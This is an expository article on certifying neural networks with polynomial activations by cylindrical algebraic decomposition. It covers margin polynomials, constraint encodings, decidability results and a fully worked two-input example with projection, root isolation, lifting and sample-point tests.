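# Certifying neural networks with polynomial activations by cylindrical algebraic decomposition

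## What it means to certify a network over a region

Certifying a neural network over a region means proving that its output has a required property at every input in that region. For networks that compute polynomials, a method from computer algebra called cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD) can in principle decide exactly whether the property holds. It divides the space of inputs into finitely many pieces on which the relevant polynomials never change sign, so one exact evaluation per piece is enough. The number of pieces can grow very rapidly with the number of input variables, which limits the trained networks the method can handle.

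### Scores, predictions and tests

The standard case is a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Its input is a list of real numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The network computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. A network for handwritten digits computes ten scores. If an image scores 4.1 for "7", 3.8 for "1" and lower for the other digits, the network predicts "7" by a margin of 0.3.

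Developers normally judge a classifier by running it on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. The result is a fair estimate of how often the network is right on similar data, but it proves nothing about inputs outside the test set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a test checks one input vector and leaves the other admissible inputs unchecked.

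Suppose that along some line of inputs the margin of the predicted class is (x − 0.55)² − 0.001, with x running from 0 to 1. The margin is positive at all eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, and its smallest value there is 0.0015, at 0.5 and 0.6. But it is negative between about 0.518 and 0.582, where the prediction changes. A fine enough grid would catch this dip but could still miss a narrower one. With many inputs, a grid also has too many points to check. Eleven brightness levels for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image give 11^784 images, a number with 817 digits.

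Trained networks have gaps like this too. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) studies networks for encrypted data, which replace the original activation functions with polynomials that match them only on a limited interval. An input that pushes an internal value outside its interval causes an overflow, which can make the output unusable. The researchers first set the intervals in the usual way, from values observed on sample data. For the larger of their two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, no image in a separate test set caused an overflow. They then searched for slightly altered versions of those images, rotated by up to 17 degrees and with some pixel noise, and found overflows for 46.7% of the images. Intervals taken from proved bounds eliminated the overflows, but accuracy on ordinary images was lower (75.1% against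 77.3%).

### The certification question

Certification replaces the test set with a region R, a continuous set of inputs over which the property must hold. Usually R surrounds one test input. It may be a box, in which each coordinate can move by at most some ε, or a ball of radius ε. Number the classes so that the prediction at the test input is class 1, and write f₁, …, fₖ for the scores. For every other class j, let gⱼ = f₁ − fⱼ. When the scores are polynomials in x, so is gⱼ, and it is called the margin polynomial for class j. The certification question is then whether

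gⱼ(x) > 0 for every x in R and every j = 2, …, k.

A digit classifier has nine margin polynomials. If all nine are positive throughout R, the classifier predicts class 1 throughout R. This assumes exact real-number arithmetic, with no rounding.

*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) treats certification as a minimisation problem, which means finding the lowest value that any margin approaches in the region and checking that this worst-case margin is positive. On a closed and bounded region, this test is equivalent to the strict inequality above, because a polynomial reaches its minimum there. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) requires only that the margins be at least zero, so a tie between two classes counts as a success, although it would fail the strict inequality.

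The answer is either a proof that the inequality holds everywhere in R or a counterexample, a point x in R at which some gⱼ(x) is zero or negative. In practice, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, verification programs search for a counterexample. If a program establishes that none exists, it reports "unsatisfiable", and the property is proved. If it finds one, it reports "satisfiable" and returns the point, which anyone can check by evaluating the network there.

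Many programs can also give a third answer, "unknown", and two standard terms describe how reliable a program's answers are. As Szász and colleagues define them, a method is sound if the property holds whenever the method returns "true", and complete if the method returns "true" whenever the property holds. It is easy for a method to be one or the other, but hard to be both. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that looks for counterexamples by trial and error and answers "true" when it finds none is complete, but its "true" is not a proof.

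Interval arithmetic is sound but not complete. For example, suppose the margin is x² − 2x + 1.5 on the interval from 0 to 2. There x² lies between 0 and 4, and −2x lies between −4 and 0, so the margin lies between −2.5 and 5.5. These bounds are correct, but the lower one is negative, so the method returns "unknown". The margin actually equals (x − 1)² + 0.5, which is never below 0.5. The computed lower bound is too low because interval arithmetic treats x² and −2x as if they could vary independently, when both depend on the same x.

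Papers define "complete" differently. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) calls a method complete if it is right whenever it declares a property false. The difference does not matter for a method that computes the exact minimum of each margin, because such a method is sound and complete under either definition. CAD is too, because given enough time and memory it ends with a proof or a counterexample.

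### Polynomial networks and where they come from

Each layer of an ordinary neural network forms weighted sums of the values it receives, adds constants, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to each result. The most studied activation in verification is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; others involve exponentials. If the activation is a polynomial such as t², every value in the network is a polynomial in the inputs, because sums, products and compositions of polynomials are polynomials. A polynomial network is a neural network whose outputs are polynomials in its inputs, either because its activations are polynomials or because its layers multiply features (values computed inside the network) together.

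A very small network has a single input x, a single hidden unit that squares it, and two classes with scores x² and 2. The margin polynomial of the first class over the second is x² − 2. Each squaring layer doubles the degree, so a network with ten such layers can have a margin polynomial of degree 1,024.

Verification tools for ReLU networks do not carry over easily to polynomial networks, which generally have no linear pieces. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who proposed the first verification algorithm for networks built on products, note that most earlier algorithms rely on ReLU networks being piecewise linear.

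One reason to train polynomial networks anyway is privacy. With homomorphic encryption, a client encrypts its data, a server runs the network on the encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the client decrypts the result. CKKS, the most common scheme for neural networks, allows only addition, multiplication and the rotation of arrays, according to Kern and colleagues. It has no operation for taking a maximum, so ReLU must be replaced. Developers often use a polynomial fitted to the original activation over an interval. In *AutoPoly-HE* (2026), training instead adjusts the coefficients of the activation polynomials together with the weights.

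Other polynomial networks come from architectures built on products of features. Such a layer computes two different weighted sums of the same inputs and multiplies the results entry by entry, which is called taking their Hadamard product. Chrysos, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Hadamard product in deep learning*, list the Group Method of Data Handling, which learned quadratic polynomials from data, among the first forms of this idea. Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026), in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, built image classifiers from products alone and matched or beat comparable networks with activations on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs. Researchers also use products to study the inner workings of language models. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) builds on transformers, the standard architecture for language, that are made of such layers. Researchers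 can analyze the weights of these transformers directly with algebra, and the models perform about as well as standard transformers on language tasks.

Networks described as polynomial are not always strictly polynomial, so each one needs checking. Chrysos and colleagues report that developers often put activation functions back between the products to stabilise training. The main models of Wang and colleagues contain no activation functions, but they use LayerNorm, which rescales the values for each input using their mean and spread. This requires a division and a square root, so the outputs are not polynomials. They also trained a version in which the rescaling factors are constants once training ends, which leaves only additions and multiplications. In this form, a network of 26 million parameters reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.9% with LayerNorm. A fairly large network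 can therefore be strictly polynomial with only a small loss of accuracy.

### Signs from sample points

For the small network above, certification depends on the sign of x² − 2. This polynomial has two real roots, −√2 and √2. Because it is continuous, it can change sign only at these roots, which divide the real line into three open intervals. Evaluating it at one point in each interval therefore determines its sign throughout that interval. Its values at −2, 0 and 2 are 2, −2 and 2, so it is negative between the roots and positive outside them.

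The two roots and the three intervals are cells, connected pieces of space described by polynomial conditions. Each cell is sign-invariant, meaning the polynomial is positive everywhere, negative everywhere or zero everywhere on it. A sample point is a point chosen to represent a cell. Arnon, Collins and McCallum (1982), in *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition I*, require an exact description of each sample point, since a rounding error could give the wrong sign.

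Suppose the test input is x = 2. The scores are 4 and 2, so the network predicts the first class. Neither of the following checks requires a decimal value for √2. With ε = 0.5, the region runs from 1.5 to 2.5. Since 1.5² = 2.25 is greater than 2, the whole region lies to the right of √2, in a cell where the margin is positive, and the prediction is certified. With ε = 0.6, the region starts at 1.4, where the margin is 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so x = 1.4 is a counterexample.

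With two or more inputs, the zeros of a polynomial typically form curves or surfaces instead of isolated points, so they no longer divide the region into intervals. Collins's *Quantifier Elimination for Real Closed Fields by Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* introduced CAD in 1975. For any finite set of polynomials, CAD splits space into finitely many cells on which every polynomial in the set has constant sign, so it is enough to check one sample point per cell. The cells are called "cylindrical" because they are stacked above the cells of a space with one variable fewer. For certification, the set contains the margin polynomials and the polynomials that describe the region R. If every margin is positive at every sample point inside R, the prediction holds on all of R.

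Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that questions of this kind are decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can always answer them. His procedure was useless in practice. According to *Recent Advances in Real Geometric Reasoning* (2015), no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its running time. CAD's running time grows more slowly, but *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) still gives its worst case as doubly exponential in the number of variables.

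Doubly exponential means that the exponent itself grows exponentially. *Algorithmic Semi-algebraic Geometry and Topology* (2007) explains that this growth occurs because CAD removes the variables one at a time, and each removal can square the degrees of the polynomials. Starting from degree 2, three squarings give 256, five give about 4.3 billion, and ten give a number with 309 digits. Ordinary exponential growth is much slower, since doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048.

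These figures describe the worst case, and many problems are easier. The growth depends mainly on the number of variables. Collins showed that, when this number is fixed, the computing time is at most polynomial in the number of polynomials, their degrees and the length of their coefficients. For a trained network, the most important factor is therefore how many inputs the region allows to vary. The image classifiers of Wang and colleagues take photographs of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 inputs.

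## Writing a trained network and its property as polynomial constraints

CAD needs polynomials with exact coefficients, but a trained network is stored as arrays of numbers. Turning the network into a question CAD can answer takes four steps: converting the weights to fractions, describing the input region by inequalities, negating the property, and asking whether any input satisfies the resulting constraints.

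### A network small enough to follow by hand

Alexandr and colleagues give the weights of a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes. Its first layer computes two weighted sums,

u = x₁ + 2x₂ and v = 3x₁ + x₂ + 1.

The activation squares both sums, and the output layer combines the squares into two scores:

f₁ = 2u² + v² + 2 and f₂ = u² + 2v² + 1.

Take (1, 0) as the test input. There u = 1 and v = 4, so the scores are 20 and 34, and the network predicts class 2. The margin polynomial is therefore g = f₂ − f₁, which simplifies to v² − u² − 1. In terms of the inputs,

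g = 8x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − 3x₂² + 6x₁ + 2x₂,

and g(1, 0) = 14. The network does not predict class 2 everywhere. At (0, 1) the scores are 14 and 13, so g is −1 and the prediction is class 1. The points where the two scores tie form a hyperbola.

The region R is the box 0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.5, −0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.5, which extends ε = 0.5 either side of the test input in each coordinate.

### Exact weights

The weights in this example are small integers, but training normally produces floating-point numbers. Each of these is an integer multiplied by a power of two, so it can be written exactly as a fraction. For example, the 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is 13,421,773/134,217,728. The constraints should contain this fraction, because replacing it with 1/10 would give a slightly different network.

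Theoretical work on verification also uses rational weights. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) represents each weight by a numerator and a denominator in binary. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) restricts weights to rational numbers so that the analysis applies to ordinary computers. The test input and ε must also be exact.

Denominators can be cleared by multiplying each margin polynomial by a positive number, which leaves its sign unchanged. Long coefficients are a bigger problem because they slow the arithmetic. With one squaring layer, a coefficient of g is a sum of products of up to three weights, two from the first layer and one from the output layer. The products contain up to seven weights with two squaring layers and up to fifteen with three. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, so a product of fifteen can need 360 bits.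 Rounding the weights to shorter fractions would speed up the arithmetic, but the proof would then apply only to the rounded network. Even with the stored weights, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds as it computes.

The weights also have to be fixed. If they may vary within some tolerance, they become unknowns, and multiplying an unknown weight by a hidden value gives a nonlinear term even in a network without activations. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that verifying such a network is as hard as solving general systems of polynomial constraints, however tight the tolerance. With fixed weights, the same network computes only weighted sums plus constants, and linear programming can check it efficiently. The weights are also unknown in training, which is equally hard in the worst case for two-layer networks without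 nonlinear activations, according to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024).

### The region as inequalities

A box needs two linear inequalities per input. The region of the example becomes

x₁ ≥ 1/2, x₁ ≤ 3/2, x₂ ≥ −1/2, x₂ ≤ 1/2.

A Euclidean ball needs only one inequality, but that inequality is quadratic. The ball of radius 1/2 around the test input, (x₁ − 1)² + x₂² ≤ 1/4, fits inside the box and touches each side. Alexandr and colleagues use the open ball, which replaces ≤ with <.

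Another common choice is to limit the total change over all coordinates, which here gives |x₁ − 1| + |x₂| ≤ 1/2. Removing the absolute values turns this into four linear inequalities, one for each choice of signs, and n inputs would give 2ⁿ. Bollig avoids this exponential growth by adding a variable for the size of each coordinate's change and limiting the sum of these variables.

For ReLU networks, the choice of input region determines whether the constraints are all linear. Wurm defines robustness for any distance, but notes that among the p-norms, only L1 and L∞ give linear constraints. The proofs that place ReLU verification in a comparatively easy complexity class rely on this linearity and fail for Euclidean balls. Polynomial networks already have nonlinear margins, so a Euclidean ball just adds one quadratic polynomial.

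The region can include more conditions, such as bounds that keep every pixel between black and white. Other properties can be encoded the same way. For networks that run on encrypted data, an overflow check tests whether a hidden value can leave its allowed interval, which is a polynomial inequality on that value. Bollig also describes a fairness property that requires the same decision for two applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender. Checking it requires two copies of the network in one query. The copies share the ordinary features, so the second copy adds input variables only for the sensitive ones.

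### Asking for a counterexample

The negated property begins with "there is an x in R", which is the form that most solvers take. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical combination of constraints, here polynomial ones, has a solution. For the example, the query consists of the four box inequalities and

8x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − 3x₂² + 6x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 0.

If these five constraints have no common solution, the prediction holds on the whole box. Any solution is an input at which class 2 does not score higher than class 1.

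With more than two classes, the last constraint becomes g₂ ≤ 0 or g₃ ≤ 0, and so on. These alternatives can also go to the solver as separate queries, each containing only one margin polynomial. A digit classifier needs nine such queries. The property holds if none of them has a solution, and a single solution refutes it.

A query for class j can omit the constraint that class j has the highest score, because gⱼ ≤ 0 at an input already means that the original class is not the only class with the highest score there. Alexandr and colleagues prove a similar result for their method, which computes the distance from the test input to the nearest change of prediction. If the test input has a unique prediction, they can ignore the other classes when comparing two scores, which reduces their system from n + k − 1 equations to n + 1.

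Whether each inequality is strict depends on how the classifier breaks ties. In Bollig's definition, a tie goes to the class with the smallest number. A predicted class c must therefore score strictly higher than every lower-numbered class but may tie with higher-numbered ones, so the query uses gⱼ ≤ 0 for lower-numbered classes and gⱼ < 0 for higher-numbered ones. In the example, a tie between classes 1 and 2 would go to class 1, so ≤ is correct. Using ≤ for every class is safe under any tie-breaking rule, though it rejects some networks that would pass under a specific rule.

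Many classifiers end with softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing the results by their sum. This keeps the classes in the same order, so the query can leave softmax out.

### Expanded and layered encodings

The query above uses the expanded encoding: the layers are multiplied out until only the inputs remain as variables. Its weakness is the degree. Alexandr and colleagues note that s hidden layers with activations of degree d give a margin of degree D = dˢ. A polynomial of degree D in n variables can have as many as

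(n + D)! / (n! D!)

monomials, which are products of variables such as x₁x₂, counting the constant term as one. For n = 2 and D = 2 the formula gives six. The margin g has only five, because both scores have the constant term 3 and it cancels.

The layered encoding keeps one variable for the output of each hidden unit and one equation that defines it. For the example, with y₁ and y₂ as the outputs of the hidden units, the constraints are the box inequalities together with

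y₁ = (x₁ + 2x₂)²,
y₂ = (3x₁ + x₂ + 1)²,
y₂ − y₁ − 1 ≤ 0.

This encoding has four variables instead of two. Multiplied out, its three constraints have 4, 7 and 3 monomials, or 14 in total. It therefore has more variables and more monomials than the expanded encoding, but none of its equations has a degree above that of the activation, however deep the network is.

Both encodings have the same counterexamples, because the equations give each hidden unit exactly one value once the inputs are fixed. Bollig proves this for ReLU networks one layer at a time, joining the formula for the earlier layers to the formula for the next layer through the values that pass between them. The same argument works for polynomial activations. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes one formula for each unit and one for each connection, so for piecewise-linear networks the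 total length grows linearly with network size.

The table compares the two encodings for networks with squaring activations. It leaves out the inequalities for the region.

| Network | Variables, expanded | Monomials, expanded | Variables, layered | Monomials, layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 2 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 inputs, three hidden layers of 2 units | 2 | up to 45 | 8 | up to 45 |
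| 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 10 units | 10 | up to 43,758 | 40 | up to 2,021 |

With 784 inputs, as for a 28-by-28 image, the expanded margin can have 308,505 monomials after one squaring layer and about 16 billion after two, which is impractical even to write down. The comparison is less simple for small networks, because CAD's running time depends more on the number of variables than on the number of monomials.

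Intermediate forms are possible. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) uses two variables per hidden unit, one for the weighted sum and one for the output. With squaring activations, each nonlinear equation then has the form y = u². Encoded this way, the ten-input network in the table would have 70 variables but at most 431 monomials. It is also possible to add only one variable. If a deep network narrows to a single unit at some layer, a variable for that unit replaces a polynomial of high degree with two of lower degree.

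Both encodings also work for layers that multiply features. A unit that multiplies two weighted sums gives one equation of degree two, and each such layer doubles the degree of the expanded margin, as a squaring layer does.

### Activations that fit and activations that do not

Polynomial activations go directly into either encoding. ReLU is not a polynomial, but it consists of two linear pieces, so the solver can treat them as separate cases. If z is the weighted sum and y the output, then either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification...*, describe ReLU without explicit cases:

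y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0, y(y − z) = 0.

The equation forces y to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. The solver may still have to consider both factors of the product. With 20 ReLU units there can be 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, though many cannot occur if some units never change sign in the region. The same approach works for max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, and for any activation made of polynomial pieces with polynomial conditions.

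Unlike the expanded encoding, the layered encoding can also describe some functions that are not piecewise polynomial, such as LayerNorm. LayerNorm maps each value x to y = (x − m)/s, where m is the mean of the values, s = √(variance + ε), and ε is a small constant. The polynomial constraints s > 0, s² = variance + ε, and y·s = x − m describe this operation exactly.

Polynomial constraints can enclose the curves of sigmoid and tanh but cannot describe them exactly. Both are smooth activations built from exponentials, and as Detailleur and colleagues explain for tanh, such functions satisfy no polynomial equation. Albarghouthi splits the inputs of the sigmoid at −1, 0 and 1 and allows a range of outputs in each interval. For an input between 0 and 1, the constraints allow any output from 0.5 to 0.73. Detailleur and colleagues give a simple enclosure for tanh, −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 and y(x − y) ≥ 0. At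 x = 0.5, it allows every y from 0 to 0.5, although the true value is about 0.46.

If the enclosing constraints have no solution, the property holds for the real network too. If they have a solution, it may use hidden values that the network never produces, but running the network on that input shows whether the counterexample is real. If it is not, more intervals give a tighter enclosure, but no finite number makes it exact. Detailleur and colleagues also propose building the network with two new activations that have exact polynomial descriptions and keep the main features of tanh and of softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

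### Which of these questions are decidable

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) study networks that control physical systems, such as a car's cruise control. Their method, VerSAILLE, turns the safety of the whole system into a property of the network. They classify networks by their activations, and their table shows for which classes the safety question is decidable. Each class includes the ones below it in the table.

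| Class of network | Example of an activation or layer | Decidable |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise Noetherian | sigmoid | not marked as decidable |
| Piecewise polynomial | x² | yes |
| Piecewise linear | max pooling | yes |
| ReLU | ReLU | yes |

A Noetherian function is a smooth function whose derivatives are polynomials in the function itself and finitely many others of the same kind. The sigmoid σ is Noetherian because its derivative is σ − σ². Tarski's result guarantees a decision procedure for polynomial networks. The paper's solver, Mosaic, handles only piecewise-linear networks, but it can check polynomial properties of them.

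The missing entry for sigmoid reflects an old problem in logic. Tarski asked whether any procedure can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Such a procedure would also decide sigmoid networks, because y = σ(t) is equivalent to (eᵗ + 1)·y = eᵗ. Isac and colleagues prove the converse for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common activation called NLReLU, which is ln(max(0, x) + 1). Their proof uses the identity

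σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1) = ln x, for 0 < x < 1.

This lets networks with these activations express logarithms, which can be used to define multiplication and exponentials. A verifier that always answered correctly for such networks would therefore settle Tarski's question. In 2026, Bollig still describes the answer as unknown. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

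Some restricted questions about sigmoid networks are easier. Isac and colleagues cite earlier work showing that verification is decidable for networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoids. They also cite a result that computing the range of a sigmoid network's output up to a chosen error is NP-complete, and therefore decidable. The converse theorem also depends on NLReLU, so it does not show that verifying networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh is as hard as Tarski's question.

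The remaining obstacle for polynomial networks is computation time. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) restates an earlier result that exact verification is ∃ℝ-complete for every nonlinear polynomial activation, including x². The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce efficiently to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The layered encoding is such a reduction. Completeness means that any such system can also be turned efficiently into a question about a network with squaring activations. A method that handles every polynomial network must therefore be able to solve polynomial systems in general, as CAD does. ReLU networks over a box are easier in theory, since Wurm shows that finding a counterexample for them is NP-complete, and ∃ℝ is at least as hard as NP.

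## Computing a full decomposition and testing its sample points

CAD uses only the polynomials in a query, not how the query combines them. The two-input network gives five: the margin g and the four polynomials that mark the sides of the box, x₁ − 1/2, x₁ − 3/2, x₂ − 1/2 and x₂ + 1/2. The algorithm first removes variables one at a time until only x₁ is left (projection). It then finds the exact points where the resulting polynomials in x₁ are zero (real-root isolation), which divide the x₁-line into cells. Finally, it extends these cells one dimension at a time (lifting).

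### What projection has to detect

A polynomial is delineable over a cell if its real roots form continuous functions that never cross and each root keeps its multiplicity. *Cylindrical Decomposition Under Application-Oriented Paradigms* uses the unit circle, x₁² + x₂² − 1 = 0, to show how easily this property can be lost. For any fixed x₁ strictly between −1 and 1, the left side is a polynomial in x₂ with two real roots, ±√(1 − x₁²). As x₁ varies, these roots move continuously and never meet, so the polynomial is delineable over −1 < x₁ < 1. It is not delineable if the interval also includes x₁ = 1, where the two roots merge into a double root.

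The discriminant of a polynomial is zero when the polynomial has a repeated root. The discriminant of ax₂² + bx₂ + c is b² − 4ac, which gives 4(1 − x₁²) for the circle. Its roots, −1 and 1, are the values of x₁ at which the upper and lower halves of the circle meet.

The resultant of two polynomials is zero where they share a root. For the circle and the line x₂ = x₁, substituting x₁ for x₂ in the circle's polynomial gives the resultant, 2x₁² − 1. Its roots, ±1/√2, are the x₁-values where the line crosses the circle. When neither polynomial is linear in x₂, a program can compute the resultant as the determinant of a matrix of their coefficients, without finding any roots. Discriminants and resultants are also zero where non-real roots coincide, so projection sometimes marks points where the arrangement of real roots does not change.

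Leading coefficients matter because a root can also go to infinity. The polynomial x₁x₂ − 1 has the root x₂ = 1/x₁, which diverges as x₁ approaches 0, and it has no root at x₁ = 0. The discriminant doesn't detect this, because the polynomial is linear in x₂ and so has no repeated roots. Without the leading coefficient, x₁, the projection would be empty and the whole x₁-line would be one cell. A program that sampled this cell at x₁ = 0 would get the constant −1 and report that the polynomial is negative everywhere, although it equals 1 at (1, 2).

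If the leading coefficient vanishes, the next coefficient takes its place, so a projection that must work in every case keeps later coefficients too. In *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition with Equational Constraints*, England, Bradford and Davenport (2019) note that most programs safely skip some of them. For example, if the leading coefficient is a nonzero constant, the others are unnecessary because it can never vanish.

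### Projecting the running example

Written as a polynomial in x₂, the margin is

g = −3x₂² + (2x₁ + 2)x₂ + 8x₁² + 6x₁.

The leading coefficient is −3, so no root escapes to infinity. The discriminant is

(2x₁ + 2)² + 12(8x₁² + 6x₁) = 4(25x₁² + 20x₁ + 1).

Substituting x₂ = 1/2 and x₂ = −1/2 into g gives its resultants with the top and bottom sides of the box. These two sides are parallel, so their resultant with each other is a constant and adds no polynomial. The other two sides are already defined by polynomials in x₁ alone. The table lists the results, with denominators and constant factors removed.

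| Source | Polynomial in x₁ | Roots |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminant of g | 25x₁² + 20x₁ + 1 | (−2 ± √3)/5, about −0.746 and −0.054 |
| g and x₂ = 1/2 | 32x₁² + 28x₁ + 1 | (−7 ± √41)/16, about −0.838 and −0.037 |
| g and x₂ = −1/2 | 32x₁² + 20x₁ − 7 | −0.875 and 0.25 |
| Left and right sides | x₁ − 1/2 and x₁ − 3/2 | 0.5 and 1.5 |

These eight roots are the critical values of x₁.

For this network, the layered encoding only adds two elimination steps before the projection above. Its last constraint involves y₂ − y₁ − 1, and its equations define y₂ as v² and y₁ as u². Eliminating y₂ with a resultant gives v² − y₁ − 1, and then eliminating y₁ gives v² − u² − 1, which is g.

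### Storing an irrational root exactly

Real-root isolation finds disjoint intervals with rational endpoints, each containing exactly one real root. One classical method uses Sturm's theorem, which counts the roots in an interval from the signs of a short sequence of polynomials. The sequence starts with the polynomial and its derivative, and each later entry is the remainder from dividing the previous two, with its sign reversed. For P(t) = 25t² + 20t + 1 the sequence is P, 50t + 20 and 3. Its values at three points are:

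| t | P | 50t + 20 | Last entry | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 | −30 | 3 | 2 |
| −1/2 | −2.75 | −5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 3 | 0 |

The number of roots between two points is the drop in sign changes. P therefore has one root between −1 and −1/2 and another between −1/2 and 0.

The second interval also contains a root of 32t² + 28t + 1, so the program keeps halving the intervals until they are disjoint. It then stores (−2 + √3)/5 as the polynomial 25t² + 20t + 1 together with the interval from −1/16 to −3/64. The larger root of 32t² + 28t + 1 lies between −3/64 and −1/32. This proves that (−2 + √3)/5 is the smaller of the two without any decimal approximation, and −3/64 can serve as the sample point between them.

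A program can also find the exact sign of another polynomial q at a stored root. It first computes a greatest common divisor to check whether q shares the root. If so, the sign is zero. Otherwise, the program shrinks the interval until q has no root inside, then takes the sign of q at any point in the interval.

### Lifting

The eight critical values and the nine intervals around them form 17 base cells. To lift over a base cell, the program substitutes the cell's sample point for x₁, isolates the roots of the resulting polynomials in x₂, and stacks new cells above the base cell.

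For the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the sample is x₁ = 1, where the margin becomes −3x₂² + 4x₂ + 14. Its roots are (2 ± √46)/3, about −1.594 and 2.927. The top and bottom of the box add roots at 0.5 and −0.5. As x₁ moves through the interval, each of the four roots traces a curve, called a section. The five areas below, between and above the sections are called sectors, so this stack has nine cells.

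When the base point is irrational, the substituted polynomial has irrational coefficients. For instance, at α = (−2 + √3)/5, g has a double root at x₂ = (α + 1)/3, which is an expression in α and so requires no new irrational number. In general the root is not such an expression, and Arnon and colleagues then compute a single algebraic number from which every coordinate of the sample point can be computed exactly.

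The number of cells in each stack depends on how many distinct roots lie above the base cell:

| Base cells | Number | Cells above each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval between the discriminant's roots, where g has no real root in x₂ | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| The other intervals | 8 | 9 | 72 |
| Critical values where two roots coincide | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| x₁ = 0.5 and x₁ = 1.5 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| All | 17 | | 137 |

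### Why one test per cell is enough

None of the polynomials changes sign within a cell. The proof has two parts, one for lifting and one for projection.

For lifting, let C be a base cell. Assume that each polynomial is either zero everywhere above C or delineable over C, and that root curves from different polynomials either coincide or never touch. Then each polynomial f has constant sign on every cell in the stack above C. This is immediate if f is zero everywhere above C. Otherwise every root curve of f is one of the sections. A section is either a root curve of f, where f is zero throughout, or it touches no root curve of f, so f has no zero on it. A sector contains no points of any section, so f has no zero there either. On a cell where f has no zero, f cannot be positive at one point and negative at another, because the cell is connected and f is continuous, so f would have to be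 zero somewhere on a path within the cell between the two points.

Projection has to make the assumption true. Over a single base point, it holds trivially. Over an open interval between critical values, no leading coefficient vanishes, so each polynomial has a constant number of complex roots, counted with multiplicity, and these roots move continuously. Non-real roots of a real polynomial come in conjugate pairs, so roots can change between real and non-real only by meeting. This would produce a repeated root, which is impossible because the discriminant is nonzero throughout the interval. The real roots therefore never merge, appear or disappear. Roots of different polynomials never meet either, because no resultant vanishes. This completes the proof for two variables.

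With more variables, the argument repeats one dimension at a time. If the cells in n − 1 dimensions meet the projection's conditions, the polynomials in n variables are delineable over those cells, and lifting gives sign-invariant cells in n dimensions. Choosing a projection for which this holds is difficult because in higher dimensions the base cells can be curves and surfaces as well as points and open regions.

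### Testing the box

Three of the 17 base cells lie in the box's x₁-range: the point 0.5, the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 and the point 1.5. The stacks above them contain 27 cells. In each stack, the roots of g lie outside the range from −0.5 to 0.5, so three cells belong to the box. Together these nine cells make up the closed box: its interior, four sides and four corners. The values of g at their sample points are:

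| | x₁ = 0.5 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0.5 | 5.75 | 15.25 | 28.75 |
| x₂ = 0 | 5 | 14 | 27 |
| x₂ = −0.5 | 2.75 | 11.25 | 23.75 |

g is positive at all nine test inputs, so the network predicts class 2 at every point of the box. The test at (1, 0) alone shows that g is positive throughout the interior, because the interior is a single cell and g(1, 0) = 14. By continuity, g is then at least zero on the sides and corners, so the other eight tests are needed only to rule out a tie there.

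The nine sample points form a 3-by-3 grid. Since g cannot change sign within a cell, evaluating it at these points proves its sign throughout every cell, whereas an ordinary test grid can miss a dip between its points.

*Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Macaulay2* (Lee, del Río and Rahkooy, 2025) gives an example in which testing points on a grid fails to show that 3 − x² and (7x − 12)(x² + x + 1) can both be positive. None of 1,001 evenly spaced points from −50 to 50 satisfies both conditions. The real roots of the two polynomials are −√3, 12/7 and √3, and both polynomials are positive between 12/7 and √3. This interval is about 0.018 wide and falls between the grid points 1.7 and 1.8. CAD cannot miss it, because CAD takes a sample point between every two neighboring roots.

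Random sampling leaves gaps too. In *Exact Evaluation of Probabilistic Programs with Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition*, Bandukara, Dahlqvist and Omidvari (2026) use CAD to compute the exact output distributions of small programs that process sensor data. They point out that the error of random sampling falls only as 1/√n for n samples, so one more correct decimal digit takes about 100 times as many samples.

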